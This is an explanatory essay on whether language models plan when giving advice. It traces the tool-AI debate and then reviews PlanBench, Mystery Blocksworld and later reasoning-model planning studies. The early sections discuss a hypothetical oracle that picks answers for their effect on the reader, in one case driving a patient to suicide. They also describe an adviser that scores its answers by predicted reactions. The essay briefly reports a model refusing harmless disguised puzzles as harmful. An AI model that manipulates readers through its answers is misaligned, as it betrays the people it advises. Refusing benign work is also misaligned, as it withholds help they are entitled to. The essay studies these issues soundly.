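# Empirical evidence on whether language models plan when giving advice

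## The claim that giving advice requires planning

Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. People ask chatbots what is true and what will happen. They also ask prescriptive questions, which are about what someone should do. For example, a bakery owner who learns that her rent will double in six months might ask a chatbot what to do about it.

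Some writers on artificial intelligence have long argued that neither people nor programs can give good advice without planning. Planning here means choosing an action or output because of a representation of what it leads to later. It need not involve consciousness or desire. If these writers are right, a system that gives good advice contains a planner, even if it only answers questions.

### Tool AI and the planning oracle

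The best-known form of the argument dates from 2011, about a decade before the present chatbots. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In the emails they made public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky asked why a very capable AI could not report what would happen instead of acting. He sketched a two-line program that passes some data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, then prints the prediction. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, since anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor and acted on the results. Karnofsky compared the safe version to Google Maps, where the user enters a destination, gets a route, changes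 the constraints if the route is no good, and does the driving.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky included this idea in a long public critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* opens with a passage that describes Google Maps as having no "utility" (a score for states of the world) that it tries to maximise. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the core of the proposal. An agent and what Karnofsky called a "tool AI" both first calculate the action that would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human.

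A closely related idea is Oracle AI, an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish his tools from oracles because people often imagined an oracle as having a standing goal, such as answering correctly, that it might pursue by unwelcome means. This difference matters a good deal for safety but has little bearing on whether giving advice requires planning.

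The important step is one that tools and agents share, which Karnofsky wrote out as a loop later in his exchange with Tallinn. For each possible action *a*, the program predicts an outcome *f*(*a*, *D*) and gives it a score *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *U* represents what the user wants. It then prints the action with the highest score. This is planning in the plainest sense. The earlier two-line program could only predict the outcome of a given action, so the user had to think up actions and compare them. Adding the loop turns a predictor into an adviser. So Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about whether a planner that only prints its results is safe, not about whether a good adviser contains a planner.

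Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied later in 2012 and called the proposed system a planning oracle. He began with the loop, since no program can try every action. Route-finders use methods such as A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, and the faster variants give up any guarantee of finding the best route. The output therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal. Even someone who can predict the result of every plan they examine still has to find the right plans to examine. His example was Rubik's Cube. It is easy to compute where any sequence of turns leads, but by his account it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need twenty moves, and fifteen more to produce a program that solves every position within twenty.

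Yudkowsky then turned to how the program presents its answer. To implement the harmless-sounding instruction "Show the user the result", a programmer has to write a rule for selecting words, such as "select the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts". Because users react to words, a program that predicts their reactions may select an answer for its effects. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that there is none and that death is near and certain, and the patient commits suicide in despair. This eliminates the disease at zero cost and makes the forecast true.

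Some readers of the reply thought Yudkowsky had generalized from a few dangerous designs to all possible designs, since Google Maps plans routes without inventing new computer science or manipulating drivers. Others pointed out that the story of the patient requires a program that predicts the effects of its own output and selects for them. A program that ranks treatments and then prints the top one doesn't do this unless someone builds it in. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view suggested that a sufficiently general predictor would model its own answers as part of the world, and might take them into account even if nobody intended it to. Nobody had a system to examine in 2012, so the dispute was left unresolved.

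The claim came up again in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth holds that the hard part is choosing a plan, whoever carries it out. If someone asks an oracle for a way to cure cancer, the difficulty is already there in the search for a plan. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", the reasoning has the same structure, but its conclusion, that one ends up with a dangerous agent, is plainly false. With "take over the galaxy", the conclusion looks plausible. He asked where between the two the argument starts to hold, and the participants offered intuitions but no threshold. As another participant remarked, chess programs do search and evaluate consequences, so the chess example counts against the conclusion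 about danger but not against the claim that the task requires planning. Still, saving a bakery is a much smaller task than taking over the galaxy, and it is fair to ask whether a task of that size requires any search.

### The argument in numbered premises

With the question of danger set aside, the reasoning about planning comes to this:

1. Once the asker's goal is known, a prescriptive question asks which action would best bring that goal about.
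2. Which action that is depends on what the options lead to later, in the asker's own circumstances, and not only on their immediate results.
3. Some askers' circumstances are new in ways that matter, so that no stored answer fits them.
4. In those cases a system can give good answers reliably only if it represents where the options lead and chooses on that basis, which is to say only if it plans.
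5. Language models do reliably give good answers in those cases.
6. Therefore language models plan, at least sometimes, when they give advice.

A further premise leads from here to Yudkowsky's patient:

7. An answer is itself an act with effects on the person who reads it, and a system that chooses its answers by their effects plans the reader's reaction too.

Under Premise 1, what someone should do is a factual question once their goal is given. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with paperclips. How many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce a great many, are factual questions that one can answer without any view on whether paperclips are worth having. Likewise, if the owner wants to keep her bakery and live off it, "what should I do?" becomes a question about leases, customers and ovens. If she hasn't said what she wants, the model has to guess,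 and a bad guess produces bad advice even when the planning is faultless.

The argument depends mainly on premises 3, 4 and 5, which are empirical. Models did poorly on early tests of premise 5, that they do well on unfamiliar problems. These tests included PlanBench, a collection of formal planning problems. A serious alternative to premise 4, that only planning could produce good answers, is that a system can do its searching in advance. *orthogonality is expensive* describes how training can produce an approximation of the best policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions, so that the system works things out once, during training, and each later answer takes a single quick calculation. An experienced baker does roughly the same when she knows at a glance that the dough needs another ten minutes. Premise 7 is independent of the conclusion in 6, since a system could plan carefully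 for the bakery without considering how its owner will react to the advice.

The claim doesn't depend on who carries out the plan. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines a perfect predictor that sits outside the universe and advises an obedient agent inside it, and he counts the pair as an "ultimate agent". Similarly, when an owner does whatever the chatbot recommends, the owner carries out the actions and the chatbot does any planning involved.

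### How a language model produces an answer

Looking for planning in a language model requires knowing where it could occur. The program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer recalculates the list for every token, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. Researchers call these intermediate numbers hidden activations. The user never sees them, but someone with access to the model's internals can read and change them. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and goes through the layers again for the next token, so a 400-token answer takes 400 passes.

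The constants in these calculations come from training. Developers first adjust them until the model predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text, then adjust them further using examples and ratings of good answers. Neither stage requires planning or rules it out. A model that produces one token at a time could still be looking ahead. The best next word often depends on where the sentence is going, and researchers have found a rhyme word represented in a model's activations before the model had written the line that ends with it.

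A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace is fed back in as input for every later token, so if a model writes "signing this contract would rule out a move", the tokens that follow can draw on that sentence. Planning could therefore take place in the trace, entirely in the hidden activations (called latent planning), or partly in each. Careful forecasts in a trace do not establish whether or where the model planned, because it may have reached its recommendation without using them.

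### Words, actions and reactions

Suppose the bakery makes a profit of $3,000 a month after paying $4,000 in rent. When the rent rises to $8,000, it will lose $1,000 a month. A hotel has offered the owner a supply contract that would add $1,500 a month starting today, but would tie her to her present premises for two years. If she turns it down, she could move after six months to a shop with a monthly rent of $5,000. The move would have a one-off cost of $12,000.

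The contract looks better next month, when it brings in $4,500 against $3,000 for moving. Over two years, though, the contract brings in $36,000 (six months at $4,500 and eighteen at $500), while moving brings in $42,000 (six months at $3,000 and eighteen at $2,000, less the $12,000). If she does nothing, the early profits and later losses cancel out. A model that recommends the contract because it compares only the options' immediate results has made a myopic choice. A model has used look-ahead if it recommends moving because it has represented what the contract would close off.

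That is planning the owner's course of action, which is the subject of premises 1 to 6. A model might instead plan the words of its answer. If it opens with "You have three options", it has to go on to list three, and some representation of them may already be shaping that opening. But a model could represent the word "relocate" in its activations twenty tokens before writing it without having computed anything about rents or hotels. The word could be represented that early simply because articles about rent increases tend to mention relocating.

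The third possibility is planning the owner's reaction, in which case the answer with the best expected result can differ from the best advice. Suppose that if the model tells her to move, there is a 60 per cent chance that she does it and a 40 per cent chance that she is too daunted to do anything. The expected result of that answer is 0.6 × $42,000, or $25,200. If she would certainly sign the contract when told to, the expected result of recommending it is $36,000. So a system that scores the owner's actions recommends moving, while a system that scores its own answers recommends the contract, unless it puts the chance that she would follow the advice to move at six in seven or higher. One of the commenters on tool AI had noticed that Karnofsky's sketch did not specify whether the prediction function predicts what follows if people carry out the action or what follows if the program outputs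 it.

Human advisers routinely predict how a listener will react to their advice, often out of kindness. This requires a model of the owner rather than of her business, so a flatterer can be good at it and still be very bad at predicting how the advice would affect the business. Persuasion experiments, in which a language model must decide what to say to get a listener to make a particular choice, test whether the model plans for reactions. They reveal very little about whether it works out what a lease would do to a business.

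### Planning and recalled plans

A model might give an excellent answer about the bakery without planning. Guides for small businesses have covered rent increases for decades, and their advice is much the same everywhere: read the lease, negotiate early, cost out a move, and look for new sources of income. A model trained on such guides can reproduce the list. That would be a recalled plan, a course of action reproduced from training data without working out its consequences afresh. Someone once worked out why a tenant should negotiate early, but the model doesn't need to do so again to give the advice. The Gradient's *When AI Plans Ahead* distinguishes planning, which explores the future, from learning, which absorbs lessons from the past.

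A model can recall advice without repeating it word for word. It may fill a familiar template with the owner's figures, or it may have learned a general mapping, like the one *orthogonality is expensive* describes, from types of trouble to types of remedy. No sharp boundary separates a very flexible habit from a small amount of planning, and some of the disagreement over language models probably comes from people drawing the line in different places.

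Changing a problem until the usual advice fails can still help distinguish planning from recall. The hotel contract is a mild example. "Look for new sources of income" is standard advice, but this new source of income costs the owner $6,000 over two years. If a model recommends signing regardless of the contract's terms, recall is the likely explanation. If its recommendation changes when the clause about the premises is removed, and changes back when the clause is restored, simple recall is a much less likely explanation. Researchers alter problems more drastically in obfuscated tasks, which are planning problems where unrelated words or random strings replace the meaningful names. The logic stays the same, but the model loses most of the cues that would connect the problem to solutions in its training data.

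### Behaviour, probes and interventions

The evidence about planning in language models comes in three grades, and they support conclusions of different strength.

Behavioural evidence comes only from a model's answers. An experimenter poses problems, scores the responses, and tests how changing the details affects them. This bears directly on premise 5, that models do well on unfamiliar problems, and it may be all that matters to an owner who only wants good advice. But it is indirect evidence of planning, because a model may get an answer right through recall or a well-trained habit. Nor does a wrong answer show that the model didn't plan, since it could look three steps ahead and misjudge the second.

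A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden activations. They might record the activations just before the first word of several thousand answers about struggling shops, and train a probe to predict which answers will recommend a move. If the probe succeeds on answers that weren't in its training data, information about the recommendation was present before the model wrote anything. But that information may come from the question rather than a plan. For example, an owner who mentions an empty shop across the street will tend to get a certain kind of answer. Researchers therefore need to check how well the wording of the question alone predicts the recommendation. Even if the probe predicts it better, this doesn't establish whether the model's later calculations depend on the information the probe found.

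Interventions test that dependence. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a problem, say with and without the clause that ties the owner to her premises, and copy an activation from one run into the other. If the recommendation changes to match the run the activation came from, the output depended on something in that activation. In steering, researchers instead add a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. With a reasoning model, they can also edit the reasoning trace, changing a forecast halfway through to see whether the final advice changes accordingly. All of these methods can mislead. A large enough push may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to planning, and a change may have no effect only because the model holds the same information elsewhere.

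To show that the model looks ahead when advising the bakery, researchers would have to alter its representation of a consequence, namely that the contract rules out a move, and find that the recommendation changes because of it. If they instead patch in an activation that represents "recommend moving" and the model then recommends moving, they have only found where it represents its conclusion, which it could have reached by habit.

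## Classical planning tests and why early models failed them

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University began testing premise 5, that language models do well on unfamiliar problems. The group gave GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, puzzles about moving blocks around a table. The puzzles came from automated planning, the branch of AI that writes programs to find sequences of actions. Experimenters can generate as many new block puzzles as they need, and a program can check every answer, which isn't possible with advice about a lease. The limitation is that moving blocks has little in common with running a bakery.

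### The parts of a planning problem

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the action can happen, and effects, facts that the action makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action. Researchers write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that programs can read.

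A standard example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it is holding, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it. "Pick up A" has three preconditions: A is on the table, A is clear, and the hand is empty. Its effects are that the hand holds A and the three preconditions become false.

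Suppose C sits on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, getting A onto B and getting B onto C, and whichever is completed first has to be undone. The fastest way to get A onto B is to move C to the table and stack A on B, but then A has to come off again before B can go onto C. Putting B on C first takes only two actions, since both blocks are clear, but it leaves A under two blocks, and the hand has to take B off C to reach it. Either way, the whole job takes ten actions. The six-action plan starts on the first part by clearing A, then puts B on C, and only then stacks A on B. Many planning programs of the early 1970s could not find this plan because they finished one part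 of a goal before starting the next. This case is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it.

The bakery owner's choice has a similar structure. Signing the hotel contract is the quickest way to raise her income, but it blocks the move to cheaper premises.

Blocksworld is easier than the example suggests, though. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati point out in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) that one can reach any goal by unstacking every block onto the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This never takes more than twice the minimum number of actions, and in the three-block case it produces the six actions listed above. Someone who knows this method can solve Blocksworld without comparing alternatives, although they still have to keep track of where each block is. A model that hasn't learned it will make wrong moves and need to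 recover from them. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues found that a model trained on failed attempts as well as correct plans scored 13 percentage points higher on Blocksworld than one trained on correct plans alone.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on such problems. Its roughly 26,250 prompts come from Blocksworld and from Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. In the main task, the prompt explains the rules in ordinary English, gives one example problem with its plan, and ends with a new problem. The 600 Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and need at most 16 actions.

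A script translates the model's answer into PDDL, and a program called VAL then goes through the actions in order, updating the list of facts. The plan fails if an action's preconditions aren't met or if the goal doesn't hold at the end. A plan with unnecessary actions can still pass. In one problem, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one, which takes four actions. It also moved the red block off a blue one, which wasn't needed, and VAL accepted the plan.

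PlanBench has seven other tasks. In four, the model has to find an optimal plan, judge whether a given plan is valid, predict the state a sequence of actions will produce, or make a new plan after an unexpected change. The other three test whether it can reuse part of an old plan, recognise a goal in a different wording, and extend the pattern in example plans to a new problem.

Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, to see how much familiar words help a model. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". "A is on B" becomes "A craves B", and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". The prompt still gives all the rules. The plan for the three blocks is now: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. Another version uses random strings of letters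 and digits.

Renaming makes no difference to conventional planning programs, which use only the logical relations between facts. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general.

### Scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The scores below are out of date. In September 2024, an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). These older scores still matter because the best-known arguments that language models can't plan are based on them.

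The figures, from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), are the numbers of problems each model solved with one example in the prompt.

| Model | Blocksworld (of 600) | Logistics (of 200) | Mystery, misleading words (of 600) | Mystery, random strings (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | not reported | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
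| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 28 | 26 | 12 |

GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 4.3 per cent of the same problems when they were reworded with misleading words. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 of them (78 per cent) found a valid plan. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solves all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

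Larger models improved on ordinary Blocksworld but not much on the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. Of the non-reasoning models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the ordinary version, solving 62.6 per cent of problems. None solved as many as 5 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld, and most solved none when the prompt contained no example.

### The case for retrieval

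Kambhampati concluded that these models weren't planning. His essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model assembles, word by word, something that resembles the plans in its training data, without working out whether the steps fit. He says this is hard to tell apart from reasoning, and compares the problem to asking job applicants why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed how applicants think when it was new, but a good answer today mostly shows that they have practised interview questions.

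Other PlanBench tasks gave some support to the view that early models copied plans rather than working them out. In one task, the new problem was the same as the example except that its goal facts came in a different order, so copying the example plan was enough. InstructGPT-3 solved 467 of these 600 problems, compared with 41 when it needed a new plan. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions. A model that worked through its plans step by step probably would, since every extra step is another chance to go wrong.

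The prediction task is the most relevant to planning. GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a sequence of actions in 191 of 600 cases, slightly fewer than the 206 in which it produced a valid plan. The comparison is rough, because the prediction task required a complete description of the final state. But it seems unlikely that GPT-4 chose its actions by their consequences when it so often predicted those consequences incorrectly.

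Kambhampati distinguishes knowing which actions are available and what they do from assembling them into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. He credits language models with much of that knowledge but denies that they can do the assembling. GPT-4's mistakes only partly fit this division. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked its Blocksworld plans under lenient rules, which allowed any action at any time and ignored whatever an action would undo. More plans passed, so interference between steps had caused some of the failures. But about 39 per cent still failed, because they lacked actions needed to reach the goal.

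But GPT-4's suggestions were often close to correct. When the researchers sent VAL's error messages back to GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds, it repaired 41 of 50 failed Blocksworld plans, though only 5 of 50 in the Mystery version. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed building systems this way, with a language model suggesting plans and other programs checking them. Such a system searches crudely, by trying a plan, finding the fault and trying another.

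One weakness of the retrieval account is that it can explain almost any success. Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems instead of 6. Kambhampati thinks such training turns planning into memory, and he accepts that more of it might raise the score further. On that view, even a perfect score would not count as planning. He may be right about Blocksworld, where a fixed recipe is enough. But if retrieval is supposed to explain both failure and success, its proponents need to predict where a model will fail. Their main prediction of this kind was that models would fail on the disguised problems, and it was correct for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

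### Constant time per token

Kambhampati and colleagues also pointed out that a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, whereas a search takes longer on harder problems. In their example, a model is asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, and a search for a proof may run forever. A model that must reply "yes" or "no" takes no longer over a hard theorem than an easy one, so it can't be searching for a proof.

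*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, cannot solve certain problems at every size if it answers immediately. The proofs depend on standard assumptions in complexity theory. One such problem is deciding whether a path connects one point in a graph to another. This is the most basic form of planning, because if the points are states and the links are actions, a path from the initial state to the goal is a plan. The path can be any length, but the transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to trace it.

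The usual reply is that written reasoning adds computation, since the model can build on whatever it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much this helps, depending on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with *n*, the length of the question:

- If it grows only as log *n*, the model gains very little.
- If it grows in proportion to *n*, the model can follow any system with a fixed set of states through a series of changes, such as five blocks under a list of moves.
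- If it grows as *n*², the model can decide whether the path exists.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of *n*.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can imitate any computer program, including one that searches for proofs, if there is no limit on the number of tokens.

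Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote and objected that step-by-step prompts or training change the original task. The objection has some force when an experimenter writes the steps. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. It solved 3.8 per cent with no help, 5 per cent when the prompt added "let's think step by step", and 59.3 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples of this kind of problem. Accuracy fell as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, so GPT-4 had not learned a general method. But if a model produces its own reasoning trace, the trace is part of how it answers, however it was trained to do so. The constant-time argument then applies to each token, not to the whole answer.

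The proofs show only that a suitable transformer exists, and training might never produce one. More recent experiments suggest that it can. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small transformers trained to combine a long series of operations into a single result. They answered perfectly at every length when they could write out a chain of steps, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) ran a small transformer in a loop. On each turn, it read a short instruction and wrote the next actions and further instructions. It solved more than 99 per cent of new Blocksworld problems by reliably following the unstack-and-rebuild recipe it had been trained on, so it did not have to search among alternatives.

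The constant-time argument also allows for a little planning within a single pass. The proofs concern problems that can grow without limit, and a network with dozens of layers might still look a few steps ahead. That may be enough to solve a problem with five blocks, or to recognize that signing a lease would rule out a later move.

### What disguised names test

If a model worked only from the rules in the prompt, new names would make no difference. GPT-4's fall from 206 solved problems to 26 therefore shows that it relied on familiar words. Those words may have prompted it to recall similar plans, or they may have guided a search, since someone who knows what blocks are can see at once that clearing A is a promising move. Disguising the names removes both kinds of help, so it is less clear how GPT-4 used the words.

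The misleading words may also hurt performance because "attack" and "feast" have strong associations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, so its result isn't evidence of whether it could plan. But these associations can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did even worse with random strings.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried to separate vocabulary from planning by adding to the prompt a key for translating the Mystery terms back into ordinary ones. GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent of the problems. This is evidence against the idea that it could plan well and was only confused by the words. But using the key adds a translation step, and GPT-4 may have failed at combining translation with planning. There is also no human score for comparison, because the 50 volunteers worked on the ordinary version.

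Success on a disguised problem is ambiguous too, because a model may recognise the domain and draw on what it remembers about solving such problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) read the reasoning traces of a much later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on problems in which random strings replaced every name. The model regularly recognised Blocksworld and three of the other seven domains from their structure alone.

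### From blocks to familiar advice

A model that fails at Mystery Blocksworld might still give the bakery owner good advice, possibly without planning. VAL rejects a whole plan if one action is impossible, but a person reading a list of suggestions can skip the bad one. Kambhampati says, similarly, that a model can list what a couple needs to arrange for a wedding, and the couple will sort out any clashes. He warns that people easily mistake such lists for plans they could carry out as written, and mentions the disappointed buyers of AI-generated travel guides.

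A model may also plan better about rents than about blocks. The bakery decision involves one conflict between two options, the words have their usual meanings, and the model has read a great deal about the consequences. Planning may not be a single skill, either. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analysed models' answers to eight kinds of formal planning question and found evidence of two distinct abilities. If scores on one formal task don't reliably predict performance on another, they are probably even less reliable for predicting the quality of advice about a lease.

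Valmeekam and colleagues once used GPT-4 as an adviser. They gave 48 people its suggested plan for a Blocksworld problem and compared them with 49 people who worked alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Only three people accepted a wrong suggestion, perhaps because anyone can check a five-block plan by following the moves. The bakery owner can't check her advice this way, because she would discover what the contract rules out only after signing it.

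## What reasoning models changed on multi-step problems

OpenAI's o1 was the first language model to do well on disguised planning problems. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the early version that had nearly mastered ordinary Blocksworld also solved 52.8 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems, where earlier models had almost always failed. It did much worse as plans grew longer, solving 23.6 per cent of Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 actions.

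Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, added scheduling problems and a second reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They accepted that reasoning models could be significantly more accurate, but called accuracy alone misleading because each question took a long time and its cost was high and unpredictable. In one case study, other ways of giving a model extra computation while it answers did just as well for the same money. They also improved o1's results by pairing it with a program that checked its plans.

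GPT-4 wrote its plan immediately, whereas a reasoning model can keep writing until it has a solution. Its cost is unpredictable because it depends on how long that takes.

### 360 new tasks in eight domains

PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Corrêa and colleagues generated much harder tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They used new tasks to reduce the risk that a model had seen the solutions during training. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

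Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The program VAL then checked each answer. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planning programs, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. These were LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu.

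The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. In the "Random" versions, random strings replaced all the names. This makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some to children with allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
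| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
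| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All (of 360) | | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planning programs. Of those programs, DecStar solved 227 and LAMA solved 204, which was level with GPT-5. Among the older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1, released four months before GPT-5, solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training in reasoning probably explains the improvement over GPT-4.1. That seems likely, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

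Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, and random names can hardly have helped, so a difference of several tasks can evidently arise by chance. Someone who knew in advance which of the three conventional programs suited each domain could also have solved 253 tasks with them. But the exact ranking hardly matters to the question of whether language models can solve unfamiliar planning problems. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had failed at most problems with five blocks.

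### Random names

Replacing meaningful words with random strings had made GPT-4 fail almost every Blocksworld problem, but three newer models declined much less. The number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 (6 per cent) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 (26 per cent) for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 (41 per cent) for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to zero. Meaningful words still help, but the best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did nearly as well without them. It wrote much longer reasoning traces for the random versions, and some reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

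Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport under their random names, but Corrêa and colleagues found no trace in which it identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With random names, its total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If its success depended on remembering how each puzzle works, the total should have fallen more in the domains it failed to recognise.

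This is good evidence against the simplest kind of recall, in which the model identifies the puzzle and reproduces a known solution. It doesn't rule out other kinds, because a model could apply a method it learned from delivery problems to a lift problem without mentioning deliveries.

### Long plans and their cost

One impossible action makes a plan invalid, so a model must be very reliable to write a long one. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will write a valid 200-step plan only about 13 per cent of the time. The models in the study wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. On the same assumption, a model would need to get each step right about 99.96 per cent of the time to have an even chance of writing a valid plan that long.

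The conventional planners typically solve a task in seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. For a task that already has a PDDL description, such as running a warehouse, a planner is the better choice. The comparison is also limited because the planners might have solved more tasks with similar resources. The models' inefficiency isn't evidence against the claim that they plan, because planning can be inefficient.

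### How close the plans come to the shortest

VAL accepts any plan that works, even one with unnecessary steps. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) measured the extra steps in plans by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan length they could calculate.

In most of these problems, the goal is to build one tower from blocks buried in separate towers. Moving an unwanted block to the table takes two actions, and so does adding a goal block to the new tower. The bottom goal block can stay where it is. If *d* blocks lie on top of the goal blocks and there are *g* goal blocks, the shortest plan has 2*d* + 2(*g* − 1) actions. In one of the easier problems, which has 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan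 has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

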